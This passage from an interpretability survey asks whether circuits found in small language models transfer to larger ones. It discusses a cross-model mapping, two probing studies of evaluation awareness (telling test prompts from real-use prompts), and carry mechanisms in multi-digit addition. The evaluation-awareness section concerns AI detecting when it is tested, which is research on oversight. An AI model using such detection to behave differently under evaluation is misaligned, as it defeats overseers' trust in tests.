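The mapping looks completely successful in the first row only because the direct method also did badly on the 3-billion-parameter Llama. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the mapping covers only about 30% of the distance from the untrained baseline to the direct result. In the Qwen models it covers 6% to 14%, even though the last pair differs in size by only a factor of two, so the difference in size is not the only obstacle.

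The mapping carried some information. It did worse on most tasks when the researchers shuffled the small model's scores, and it often worked on tasks left out of its training. Matching layers by relative depth was no better than an untrained mapping, so a researcher can't assume that a head halfway up a small model corresponds to one halfway up a large model. Training the mapping also requires interventions on the large model, and the method matches components by importance, which doesn't show that they do the same thing.

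*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that circuits for tasks combining several operations differed between architectures even when the models were similar in size, at about 1 billion parameters. If this holds for larger models, a circuit found in Llama 3 70B would not carry over to Mistral Large or GPT-4. The safest small model to study is therefore usually one from the same family as the large model.

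### Following one signal across many sizes

Researchers can also track a single internal signal through a series of models. Two studies did this for evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test prompt from one in real use, and reached opposite conclusions.

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) examined 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. In each layer, they subtracted the average activation for deployment prompts from the average for test prompts, and used the resulting direction as a probe on 400 new prompts. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random test prompt above a random deployment prompt, which is 0.5 for guessing. The best layer's AUROC rose with model size, roughly as a power law.

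They had left the Qwen models out of the main analysis because these didn't fit the pattern, which they linked to possible exposure to benchmark data. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included them and sampled more sizes within a family. He also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test:

| Model | Best probe's AUROC | Depth of the best layer | Accuracy when asked |
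|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.71 | 33% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.79 | 96% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.79 | 97% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.69 | 56% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.75 | 2% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.73 | 3% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 89% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.66 | 98% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.59 | 30% | 51% |

The signal does not grow steadily with model size in either family, and in Gemma 2 it shrinks. With 200 prompts of each kind, the sampling error of an AUROC near 0.75 is about 0.02, so the fall between the 3B and 7B Qwen models is probably real, but the difference between 14B and 32B may not be. Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the test, although he could not rule out that they had seen other writing about AI evaluation.

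The change in depth is the more important result for transfer. Manek suggests, cautiously, that larger models may represent the context more abstractly and earlier. But the best probe in Qwen2.5 14B was at a depth of 2%, which is the first of its 48 layers. Manek recorded activations before each layer's attention, so at that point the model had only looked up each token's embedding and had not combined any words. The probe's score, averaged over a prompt, therefore depends only on which tokens the prompt contains and how often. The probe was in effect a weighted word count, which is little evidence of whether the model recognises a test.

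Similar AUROCs at two model sizes can therefore come from quite different information. Neither study intervened on the signal to test whether the models use it. To look for a signal from the last layers of the 3B model in the 14B model, a researcher would need to compare matching stages of processing and test whether the signal in each model affects its answer.

### A worked case: multi-digit addition

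Wen and colleagues chose Qwen3-4B to study how language models add numbers. The model treats each digit as a separate token, so they could examine the calculation one digit at a time. They ran everything on a single consumer graphics card. The Qwen3 family also includes larger and smaller models, which are required for the transfer test.

In the ability check, Qwen3-4B had to add three 10-digit numbers. It got 86% of the digits right but only 28% of the complete sums, so it succeeded and failed often enough for both to be studied. Almost all the wrong digits were off by one (93% in the position studied most closely), which suggests that the errors came from carrying.

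**The proposed mechanism.** For each answer digit, the carry depends on the columns to its right. If r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column, r₂ in the one after it and so on, then

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

and the correct carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 345 + 457, Φ = 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02, so the carry is 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with some random error, of typical size σ, and rounds the estimate down. Mistakes should then be common when Φ is close to a whole number and rare when it is halfway between two. If δ is the fractional part of Φ, the probability of a mistake is

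P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z.

The mistakes did cluster near whole numbers, and the best fit had σ = 0.05. Probes on the last layer could read the column sum with 99% accuracy and the carry with 97%. Both became readable quite suddenly at layer 24 of 36.

When the researchers recalculated suspicious digits from a decoded column sum and the true carry, accuracy rose to 96%. It rose only to 90.5% when they used the true column sum and a decoded carry, so most of the difficulty is in the carry.

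Wen and colleagues also averaged the activations for cases with an answer digit of 4 and a carry of 1, and separately for cases with a 5 and a carry of 2, then pushed individual activations along the line between the two averages. The model's answer changed after a smaller push in cases with Φ close to 2 than in cases further away. However, they did this in the last layer, just before the model picks a token. The line between the averages also runs from "4" to "5", so pushing along it would change the digit whether or not the model had used a carry to get there. They acknowledge that they have not located the full circuit.

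**The test in other models.** They repeated the analysis in Qwen3-8B, with 12-digit numbers, and in Gemma-3-4B. Both had a similar arrangement of activations and similar clusters of mistakes. The last column below is the error rate that the formula gives if Φ is equally likely to have any fractional part, which comes to about 0.8 × σ:

| Model | Digits right | Whole sums right | Fitted σ | Digits wrong | Digits wrong by the formula |
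|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 28% | 0.05 | 14% | 4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 73% | 32% | 0.07 | 27% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93% | 56% | 0.05 | 7% | 4% |

The formula describes where mistakes occur more accurately than how many occur. The result is moderate evidence that the pattern holds across two model sizes and two model families, but the larger Qwen model is only twice as big as the smaller one, and both already have the ability.

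To complete the test, a researcher would go down to Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-0.6B and find the size at which the model stops solving these sums. If larger models succeed because they estimate Φ more precisely, σ should increase as the models get smaller. If the smaller models look only one column ahead instead, a few well-chosen sums should reveal it:

| Sum | Φ for the hundreds digit | One-column lookahead that assumes no carry | Noisy estimate with σ = 0.05 |
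|---|---|---|---|
| 340 + 450 = 790 | 0.90 | Right | Wrong 2% of the time |
| 345 + 452 = 797 | 0.97 | Right | Wrong 27% of the time |
| 345 + 457 = 802 | 1.02 | Wrong | Wrong 34% of the time |

This comparison needs only prompts, so it also works on closed models. Errors alone have already suggested that one closed model changes method. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) fitted a single formula for how accuracy falls as the numbers get longer. The formula fitted Gemini Flash and DeepSeek but failed completely for Gemini Pro. When the prompt required a particular digit-by-digit procedure, it fitted all three. The researchers suspect that without this instruction, Gemini Pro uses different algorithms for different lengths.

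The mechanism would fail to transfer if the larger model's mistakes did not cluster near whole values of Φ, or if changing its carry signal did not change the answer as predicted. Dalton applied the second test strictly to Olmo-3-7B while it worked through sums in writing. In 345 + 432 = 777, for example, changing the carry into the tens column from 0 to 1 should give 787, and any other answer would count against the mechanism.

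Probes could read the carries in Olmo-3-7B, but interventions could not reliably control them. One method learned which part of an activation to swap between two problems. It produced the predicted answer in 1 of 64 cases after supervised fine-tuning and in 8 of 64 after reinforcement learning. Directly patching the activations of eight tokens at layer 27 failed in all of another 64 cases. Dalton notes that the carry may be spread over many places or stored in a form these methods miss, so these results don't prove the model lacks a carry mechanism.

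It also doesn't contradict the steering result in Qwen3-4B, where the intervention came much later and had to change only one digit. A fair comparison would apply Dalton's standard to Qwen3-4B, at layer 24 or just before it, and then to the larger Qwen3 model.
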